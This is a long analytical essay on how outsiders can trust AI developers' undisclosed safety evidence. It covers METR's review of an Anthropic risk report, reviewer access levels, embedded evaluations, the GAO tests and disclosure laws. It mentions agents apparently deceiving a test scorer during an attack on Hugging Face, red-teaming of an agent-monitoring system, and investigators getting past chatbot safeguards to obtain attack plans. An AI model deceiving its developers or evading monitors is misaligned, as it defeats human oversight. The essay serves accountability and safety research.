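When a document is too dangerous to release, its holder can show it to an outside reviewer. Readers still have to trust the reviewer's account of what it contains, but the reviewer usually has less to gain from the claim than the party making it. This helps only if the reviewer is competent enough to notice a problem and free to report it.

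Suppose a reviewer endorses 90% of sound claims and, because of limited time and access, 20% of unsound ones. An endorsement is therefore 4.5 times as likely for a sound claim as for an unsound one, so a reader who began at even odds should think an endorsed claim 82% likely to be sound. Now suppose the developer can quietly hire three such reviewers and publish any endorsement it gets. If their mistakes are independent, at least one will endorse a sound claim 99.9% of the time and an unsound one 49% of the time. A published endorsement is then only about twice as likely for a sound claim as for an unsound one, and the same reader should think the claim 67% likely to be sound.

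### The terms that decide what a review is worth

A reader who wants to know how much to trust a review should look for five things in its terms.

- Who picked and paid the reviewer? A developer can choose someone whose opinion it can guess, as Anthropic could when it sent Amazon's report on Fable 5 to Katie Moussouris. A reviewer who needs the next contract also has a reason to be gentle.
- What did the reviewer see, and who selected it? METR and Redwood Research could estimate how many agents joined the Hugging Face attack only after OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts.
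- Who may redact the findings, and on what grounds?
- Can the developer block publication altogether?
- May the reviewer say that the access was inadequate? Without this right, "we found no problem" could come from someone who looked everywhere or from someone who saw almost nothing.

A veto over publication does less damage if the public knows that a review is under way. In the example above, suppose there is only one reviewer and the developer blocks every report that doesn't endorse the claim. A reader who knows that the review took place and sees no report should put the chance that the claim is sound at about 11% (0.1 / 0.9). If nobody announced the review, the reader can't tell that a report is missing.

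### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In a risk report dated February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development (R&D) in any field. METR, an outside reviewer, assessed that argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which it worked on from 6 March to 27 April.

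Most of Anthropic's tests of how well a model works on its own had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, with modest improvements to the surrounding software. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

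METR used both public and non-public evidence. The public evidence included the risk report, the model's system card, METR's own measurements of Claude models and what people had learned from using Opus 4.6. Anthropic also gave METR an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research, the survey questions, and details of how it had followed up with participants. An earlier review of a different Anthropic report had given METR five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

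The result looked much weaker in light of the survey questions. The lowest probability participants could choose was "less than 50%", so Anthropic could have reported the same reassuring result even if all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher.

Anthropic disclosed in the system card that five participants had at first given higher answers. It contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR objected that Anthropic had followed up selectively with people whose answers implied more risk. Such a follow-up can correct only mistakes that overstated the risk, because it misses anyone who misread the question and gave a reassuring answer. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed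 anyone hard.

Anthropic also told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR therefore considered the "none of the participants" statement inaccurate. It wrote one version of its review for the report as it stood and another that assumed Anthropic would correct the statement.

METR disagreed more fundamentally with Anthropic about what the survey could show, even if every answer was right. Anthropic considered the risk low as long as AI research was not fully automated. METR pointed out that AI systems could run all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research, and that this alone might speed up AI development enormously. It also wanted an explicit argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research.

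Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that Anthropic's evidence was "inadequate to establish this", and that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report. It agreed largely because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. The non-public information also helped, but it was not enough without this outside evidence.

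The review shows that METR's agreement with Anthropic rested heavily on things that outsiders could observe, including months of public use. A reader who heard only that METR agreed would probably assume that the secret evidence was strong. Most of those months came after the February report, so they can't show that Anthropic's grounds were adequate when it wrote the report. Nor are they evidence about Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic announced before METR had finished and that the review does not cover.

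Anthropic had the right to redact sensitive information and to veto the review, but it did neither. If it had redacted anything, METR could have said so, and METR was free throughout to say publicly that it was reviewing the report. Anthropic's willingness to allow the criticism to be published counts in its favour, but it had less reason to veto a review that endorsed its main conclusion. METR says it wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep the non-public evidence from everyone else.

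### How much a reviewer can see

A reviewer's access can range from questioning a model for a few days to working inside the company. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into access to the model, information about the model, and time.

The information a reviewer receives can be sorted into three levels. For a developer's own test results, minimal information is an assertion, such as a yes or no answer to whether the reviewer's findings contradict the developer's. OpenAI once gave METR an assurance of this kind. Substantial information includes the method, the sample size and the uncertainty of each result. Comprehensive information includes full internal reports and transcripts, which let a reviewer check whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test. Anthropic gave METR the survey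 questions but only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so that review falls somewhere in the middle.

Charnock and colleagues combine these with three kinds of access to the model:

- Access Level 1 joins minimal information, with somewhat more about safeguards, to "black-box" access. The reviewer can question the model and read its answers and reasoning, with its safety filters on or off, but can't look inside it.
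- Access Level 2 adds substantial information and "grey-box" access, which lets the reviewer retrain the model on chosen examples and see how probable it considers each possible next word.
- Access Level 3 adds comprehensive information and "white-box" access to everything that happens inside the model.

Charnock and colleagues propose at least 20 working days for the first two levels and more for the third. External testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Extra access of one kind doesn't fully make up for a lack of another. A reviewer with three days to read a thousand pages will miss most of what is in them. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer the second level without much danger. They found no case of outside evaluators getting white-box access to a model whose weights were private.

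Readers also need to know how much confidence the reviewer's access can support. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading developers.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditors do | How far they can detect deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Test one system and read selected documents | Hardly at all; they rely heavily on the company's statements |
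| AAL-2 | Months at least | Repeat a sample of the company's tests, read internal records and interview staff in several departments | They may catch honest errors but are less likely to catch fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Examine any system or decision and monitor continuously | They look for deliberate deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Use several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks on the hardware | They can rule out deception large enough to matter |

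In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 to be the highest level reached in existing practice and recommended AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies. The top two levels were not yet feasible. METR's review of the risk report comes closest to AAL-1, since METR depended on documents and summaries that Anthropic supplied. If Anthropic had invented the survey answers, METR would have had little chance of finding out.

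### What the reviewer may publish

A reviewer who works inside the company can check more of what staff say against what the systems do. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. The company fixed one of them within a day. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement an embedded assessment and sets out four options for what the public learns. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents much as an employee would.

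1. Nothing, not even that the review took place. The developer may still fix what the reviewer found, but nobody outside can hold it to that.
2. A statement naming the developer and giving the purpose and dates of the review. This can do harm, because people may take the fact of a review for a good result.
3. A summary of the scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations, without the detailed evidence. The developer may press the reviewer to leave out awkward matters, such as a near miss that hurt nobody but revealed a serious weakness.
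4. A detailed report that also explains the methods, the evidence and the reasoning, so that readers can tell a well-supported finding from a tentative one.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. Under their proposal, the developer could correct factual errors and redact narrowly defined sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affected the conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects the others.

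They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the review. The clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company withhold a promised report whenever the findings were bad enough. Charnock and colleagues want guarantees that developers can't do this.

Dario Amodei proposed a very similar limit on redaction in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Charnock and colleagues, the developer could remove information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

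The weak point in this rule is the term "commercially sensitive". A finding that a developer's safeguards don't work is bad for business, so a developer that decides for itself what to redact could truthfully apply the term to almost any serious criticism. The rule works much better if the term covers only listed kinds of trade secret, such as training methods, and if the evaluator can tell the public when a redaction has gone too far.

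Companies have kept different amounts of control over outside reports. OpenAI had very broad redaction rights over the outside report on the Hugging Face attack. For a broader METR report on risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies gave up the right to approve publication. But METR removed some supporting context without marking each removal, so readers can't tell where the evidence is thinner.

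### Whether Anthropic and OpenAI kept their pledges

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an outside team with ongoing access. Sam Altman pledged on the same day that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access. By December, Anthropic had fulfilled most of its pledge, while OpenAI had begun a much narrower programme.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions in limited categories such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model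 architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that if METR thinks the redactions are excessive, it may say so publicly without revealing what they cover.

Those terms are much stronger than the ones METR accepted in the spring, and they fix the main weakness in Amodei's rule. But they do not apply to everyone Anthropic calls an evaluator. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier may publish without permission, but those in the lowest tier, including the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's consent to publish. Readers of a favourable review by an "independent evaluator" at Anthropic should therefore check the evaluator's tier.

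On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which study how AI models behave, and with Goodfire, which studies what happens inside them. OpenAI said the four assessors would get what each evaluation needed, including source code, training data, unfinished models and discussions with staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

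The assessors' own descriptions are more modest. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working for four months, with "scoped rules of access", on whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks spent reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and selects the staff whom Apollo may interview. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would cover less than METR had proposed. (The publisher of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI, but these details come from the companies' own announcements.)

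The summary of NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme "much more restrictive" than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors could ask to speak to staff not already approved, according to HeadTopics' copy of the NPR report.

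OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement it had signed with five other companies in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and thought the programme might well satisfy the accord but did not meet Altman's pledge. He is right about the pledge on the published terms, because an employee can normally talk to colleagues without the company approving each one.

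| Term | METR's risk-report review | METR inside Anthropic | Apollo inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About seven weeks | From October; Amodei promised ongoing access | Four months |
| Material | Documents and answers that Anthropic supplied | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can use | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour |
| Contact with staff | A shared message channel | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can ask for others |
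| Publication | Anthropic could veto it but did not | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo plans public reports |
| Saying what was missing | METR could disclose that redactions had occurred | METR may call redactions excessive | Apollo may explain its conditions and limits |

The last row describes the best part of OpenAI's arrangement. If OpenAI refuses to provide something important, Apollo can at least tell readers that its conclusions don't cover it.

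### Objections to relying on reviewers

A reviewer who writes a harsh report may not be invited back. Charnock and colleagues would reduce this pressure by fixing access rights in advance and forbidding payments that depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues would standardise contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want researchers to find ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the company under review. METR's record is mildly reassuring, since both Anthropic and OpenAI invited it back after it had published criticism or unflattering findings. But METR is so well known that dropping it would attract attention, whereas a smaller organisation could lose its access without anyone noticing. While the arrangements are voluntary, no contract can oblige a company to renew them.

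Qualified reviewers are also scarce. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected the METR team to spend most of its capacity just keeping up with the documents. Reviewers can read less if they are allowed to choose a random sample. That works for faults that occur in many records, such as a monitor that often misses bad behaviour, but it will probably miss a single bad decision recorded in one email. Brundage and colleagues also propose accrediting auditors and letting several organisations combine their expertise, which should help eventually. Until then, a review is more useful if it is narrow enough for six people to finish.

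Developers worry that reviewers will leak secrets or take what they learn to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site can be safer than working remotely, because the company can supply the laptops, log what reviewers open and stop them taking copies away. They also argue that reviewers who agree to wait before joining a competitor may be less of a risk than employees who can move to one directly. These are good protections against theft, but the on-site controls can weaken the review if the company can read the reviewers' notes or decide which notes they may take out of the building.

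The last objection is that reviewers and developers come from the same small circle. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce among its authors, so three of OpenAI's four assessors employ people who helped write a leading proposal for what an audit should be. Shared assumptions can lead honest people to overlook the same problem. Charnock and colleagues reply that excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would leave too few people who could do the work. They prefer disclosing conflicts, rotating staff and requiring waiting periods between jobs.

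Where there are too few people to rotate, they suggest having colleagues who don't work inside the company check the findings from time to time. Anthropic's arrangement makes this difficult, because even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. Organisations from other fields may help more. Anthropic is also using the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and has held early talks with Hugging Face, whose staff recently investigated a developer's agents from the victim's side.

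## What regulators publish and how courts treat secret evidence

The outside reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI see only what the companies agree to show them. A legislature can require developers to report incidents, and a court can order an unwilling party to produce documents. But governments keep some things secret, and their testers mostly rely on developers' cooperation too.

### CAISI's assessments and the instruction to stop

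CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, used to publish some of its assessments. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Outsiders could repeat part of this work, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and some of the benchmarks were public. CAISI had built others with universities and other agencies and kept the questions private, which protects the tests. But the Commerce Department also promotes American industry, and Howard Lutnick cited the results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI, so critics had good grounds to want tests they could repeat. A gap of 94% to 8% is probably too large to come from a slightly unfair choice of questions, though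 a gap of a few points on a private benchmark would deserve much less trust. CAISI could have answered the critics without making its questions public by asking another country's institute to run them on the same models.

In June 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented a new executive order on AI, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times. The story's unnamed sources said CAISI was still testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the request, saying that the whole administration was "working closely together".

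The story describes officials upset at Cairncross's growing influence over testing, so some of the sources may have been on the losing side of a dispute inside the administration. But the sources also said that the White House had made CAISI take down a May announcement about testing models from Microsoft, Google and xAI, and others could check that the page was gone. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) had already reported its disappearance, a week after the department announced the agreements. This makes it more likely that the sources were well informed. Senator Budd's (2026) letter to Cairncross of 26 June adds no confirmation, since it refers to press reports of the halt.

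The halt was supposed to last while officials implemented the order. The White House says that on 1 August it finalised its framework for reviewing models before release, so that reason has probably weakened, but there appears to be no public statement ending the halt. CAISI has kept working, and in July the Commerce Department's export-control chief said it was responsible for the analysis behind the Fable 5 order. While the halt lasts, the lack of a CAISI report is not evidence about a model either way, because CAISI may well have a result that it isn't free to publish.

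### The UK institute's practice

The UK's AISI still publishes some results, including those from its test of Mythos Preview. AISI said in a 2024 statement of its approach that it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game them, and would publish only a selection of results. It also said that it was not a regulator and would not declare any model safe. It has released its testing software, Inspect, so outsiders can build similar tests without seeing AISI's questions.

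A reader of a published AISI result doesn't know how many other results AISI has withheld, or whether those were more alarming. AISI could publish a list of every model it has tested, with a date and a note on whether results will follow. The list would be almost useless to an attacker. But developers might object, and AISI needs their goodwill because they give it access voluntarily.

### The GAO report on chatbots and attack planning

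The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for the US Congress, avoided that problem by testing AI platforms without asking permission. In spring 2026 its investigators posed as ordinary users to see whether Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT would help plan an attack. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario with an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators met some resistance from all four platforms but got usable information from each within 12 hours. GAO called the resulting plans largely viable.

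GAO released the report on 18 November without the prompts, the methods for bypassing the safeguards or the attack instructions, and didn't say which platform had produced which plan. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director who led the work, told Cybernews there had been "rigorous internal debate" over whether to publish at all (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, 2026).

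Readers therefore can't check the plans, but FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO showed the results to outside experts, who confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect. GAO also disclosed mistakes in the plans. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and an attack date that didn't match any scheduled event.

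The companies' replies are probably better evidence than the unnamed experts' opinions. All four companies had a strong reason to contradict GAO, and at least OpenAI had the details, because it used a newer model to rerun the requests behind 325 of the responses. OpenAI complained that the report didn't clearly separate what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators added. But in the replies that MeriTalk and IBTimes UK describe, no company denied that its model had provided information that could help an attacker.

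The report has no baseline comparison. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had given the investigators anything that an internet search wouldn't, and GAO answered that a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside the scope of its work. This is a serious gap, and secrecy doesn't explain it, because GAO could have given a second team 12 hours with a search engine and no chatbot, had the same experts judge the plans, and published only the verdicts. MeriTalk notes that the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, so without such a test nobody can tell how much of each plan came from the chatbot.

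Some descriptions of the report went further than its evidence. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested it, said that a terrorist could log on to an AI platform and leave with a "concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours. Cybernews wrote that the chatbots did in hours work that would normally take weeks or months, but GAO had said it did not measure any gain in speed. GAO also agreed with Anthropic that its own trials were too few for statistical significance. Even if results from the four platforms are pooled, four successes in four tests are compatible with a true success rate as low as 40%.

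GAO was probably right not to say which platform went with which plan. Each platform was tested only once, and the tests used two different scenarios, so readers would have ranked the companies on almost no evidence. An attacker would also have learned which platform to try.

### What the law requires developers to disclose

Several governments now require developers to disclose some of what they know. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report with each new leading model. They may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Developers don't routinely have to send the full version to anyone, though the state's attorney general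 could presumably demand it in an investigation.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary of anonymized, combined information about the incidents.

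The definition of such an incident is narrow. It mostly requires death, injury or another harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens during a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face caused no reported injuries, so any duty for OpenAI to report it would probably have come only from the deception clause. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute whether the agents had deceived the company or only a test's scorer, and how much the episode raised the risk of a catastrophe.

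New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's law adds outside audits. The European Union (EU) relies more on confidential reporting. Developers who have signed its code of practice give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. They can redact these reports only where national security law requires it.

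| Law | What the public gets | Who sees more | Maximum penalty for false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions; yearly incident summaries | The Office of Emergency Services sees incident reports and summaries of risks from models in internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks; annual reports from a new state office | That office, in the Department of Financial Services, sees incident reports | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
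| EU AI Act and code of practice | A summary of the model report, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | The AI Office sees the full report | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading answers to its requests |

The American penalties are too small to deter a large company by themselves. Suppose a false safety claim would bring a developer $20 million in extra sales and has a 10% chance of being proven false. A $1 million penalty would then cost the developer $100,000 on average. If the developer had a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum EU penalty would be $300 million, or $30 million on average, which is more than it stood to gain. A proven lie would also damage its reputation, wherever it was penalized.

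Still, a penalty makes a specific statement more credible, because the developer has something to lose if it is false. It does much less for a vague statement, because a regulator can prove that a developer lied about the number of tests it ran but would struggle to prove that it lied in calling its safeguards "robust". California also exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer can therefore avoid a penalty by saying less, and readers should notice when a report becomes vaguer after such a law takes effect.

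### The lawsuit over the White House testing framework

These laws apply to developers. People mostly use the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to get the US government's own records. Under FOIA, an agency can withhold a record only under one of nine exemptions, and it must release any part that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material.

A requester who sues has to argue about documents that only the agency has read. Courts therefore usually require the agency to provide a Vaughn index, named after *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973). In it, the agency lists each withheld record, describes it without revealing the contents, and explains which exemption it claims and why. The requester can then challenge the exemptions one at a time.

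On 7 August 2026, the non-profit Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests about the voluntary framework under which the White House reviews leading AI models before their release. It sued four agencies on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group complained that the administration had described the framework only in general terms and had not disclosed its contents, the companies involved or its legal basis. In a declaration to the court, Protect Democracy (2026) said that two of the agencies had not acknowledged the requests, and that a third had asked the group to paste the text into an email because the agency did not accept attachments.

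In mid-September the group narrowed its request to four categories: the text of the framework, the terms on which companies join a government clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying "trusted partners", and the legal authority for the two programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides also reached an agreement that month. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director answered for all four agencies, which had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. Protect Democracy posted the letter and index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes in detail.

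| Withheld records | Pages | Date | Grounds claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | National security; a 2015 cybersecurity law; privileged government communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 emails and letters to AI developers identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

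The index still shows that the framework exists as a seven-page document, dated one day before the White House said it was final. It also shows that officials were clearing trusted partners for early access to a model by 25 June, more than a month earlier.

A missing record tells outsiders more than an agency's silence does once the agency has searched for particular records and listed what it found. Either the record doesn't exist or the search was poor. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, and its only record on legal authority is a draft order that predates the framework by two months. If the search was thorough, officials may have launched the framework without a separate written analysis of their power to do so. They could also have relied on the published executive order, which would be less remarkable.

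The government says it compiled the lists of trusted partners from confidential customer lists, and a company could reasonably object to the release of its customers' names. That is a good reason to black out the names in 28 letters, but a much weaker reason to withhold the letters in full.

The privilege claim over the framework is also open to question. One privilege the government cites protects the discussion that leads up to a decision, and courts don't normally let an agency use it to hide the rules it finally adopts. Another protects communications with the president and his close advisers, and it can cover final documents. Both would be harder to claim if officials have given the framework to participating companies, because the exemption that covers these privileges is meant for communications within the government.

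The national security claim will be the hardest to overcome. The letter says that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security", and a framework that described what classified tests look for might well be sensitive. But TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that a White House spokesperson had earlier given a different reason for the secrecy, which was that the administration would not publicise material merely because it was unclassified. This suggests that at least some of the material about the framework was not classified. It is also hard to believe that none of the seven pages, including the definition of a "covered model", could be released safely.

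As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling in which a court assessed the government's reasons.

### How judges deal with evidence that one side can't see

In a case like this the judge can read the withheld records in private, which lawyers call inspection *in camera*. Reading sixty pages would take an hour or two, and the judge could check whether the index describes the records fairly and whether the agency has withheld any harmless passages. But the judge hears only the government's explanation of what would be dangerous to release, and American courts usually defer heavily to the government on national security.

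Courts sometimes give the other side an unclassified summary of secret evidence. In American criminal trials, a judge may approve a summary in place of a classified document if the defendant could mount a defence about as well with the summary as with the document. Because the judge can check the summary against the document, it deserves more trust than a summary that an agency writes for the press.

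British courts can also appoint a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who reads the secret evidence and argues for the excluded party in closed hearings. Parliament created the role for immigration cases in 1997 and extended closed hearings to ordinary civil cases in 2013. After reading the secret material, the advocate normally needs permission to discuss the case with the excluded party, even to ask where they were on the day of an alleged meeting. The House of Lords reduced this problem in 2009 when it ruled that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements and contacts, must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their advocate effectively.

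A special advocate in a dispute about an AI model would also need a security-cleared technical expert, because a good lawyer might notice that a witness had contradicted himself but miss that a test had no baseline.

*Ralls v. CFIUS* is the leading American decision on what government evidence a company may see. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to give up four wind-farm projects in Oregon near airspace used by the US Navy. Ralls did not learn what evidence the order rested on. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled that the government should have told Ralls about the action, shown it the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to respond, but did not have to reveal anything classified.

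This rule helps a company when the important evidence is unclassified. If all of that evidence is classified, the company may get a short file with nothing useful to rebut. Outsiders can still learn something from a short file, because the government must then either ask the court to rely on secret evidence or defend its decision without it.

In *TikTok v. Garland*, decided in January 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The government had filed classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see, but the Court wrote that it had based its decision on the public record alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch added that he was glad the Court had declined to consider the classified evidence.

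The decision shows that the government could win without the classified file, largely because the Court accepted Congress's prediction of what China might do with Americans' data. It therefore doesn't show whether the file was strong or weak. An agency that wants people to believe a claim about an AI model would be safer relying on public evidence alone than asking readers to assume that its unpublished evidence is stronger.

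### Anthropic's challenge to its supply-chain-risk designation

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which would keep military contractors from using Claude. The Pentagon made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

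In the California case, the government had to produce the record behind its decision. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called that record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued on 27 August 2026. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official. Two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging came before the memorandum, so it is weak evidence of the reasons for them.

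The memorandum mainly argued that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude once it was running in a national security system. The government backed away from this in court. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The remaining claim was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

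Lin compared this claim with what officials had done. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. After the designation, the Pentagon kept negotiating with the company and told it that they were "very close". The government was also discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos. Before the dispute, the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Officials who feared sabotage would probably not have done most of these things. None of this evidence required a secret file, and it was harder for the government to explain away than anything Anthropic said in its defence.

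Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and acted arbitrarily. She rejected one of the company's constitutional claims and some claims against individual agencies.

But the D.C. Circuit, which heard the challenge under the other law, refused in April to suspend the designation, citing the risk of interfering with the Pentagon during an active military conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the conclusion that continued use of Claude was a security risk. He pointed to tasks Claude had refused to perform for government users, and to a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. He thought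 the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage".

The government had dropped the backdoor claim in this case too. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The firm also notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. These may include an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that the government cited repeatedly in its California briefs. Lin found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that nothing in the record suggested malice or even negligence.

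The two courts disagreed less about the facts than about what the government had to prove. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, citing Anthropic's later petition, reports that the majority in Washington read the law as depending on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, the government had to show that Claude might not do what the Pentagon wanted, not that Anthropic might sabotage anything. Anthropic had openly said there were two things it would not allow. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. Someone told only that a court upheld Anthropic's designation as a national security risk could easily think the judges had seen proof of a hidden danger.

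Deference also affects how much an outsider can learn from a ruling about the government's evidence. Suppose, using invented rates, that a deferential court upholds 90% of well-founded security decisions and 60% of badly founded ones. A reader who started at even odds should then think a decision is 60% likely to be well founded if the court upheld it (0.9 / 1.5), and 20% likely if the court struck it down (0.1 / 0.5). A government's loss under such a standard is therefore much more informative than its win, although a court can also strike down a well-founded decision because officials broke the rules in making it.

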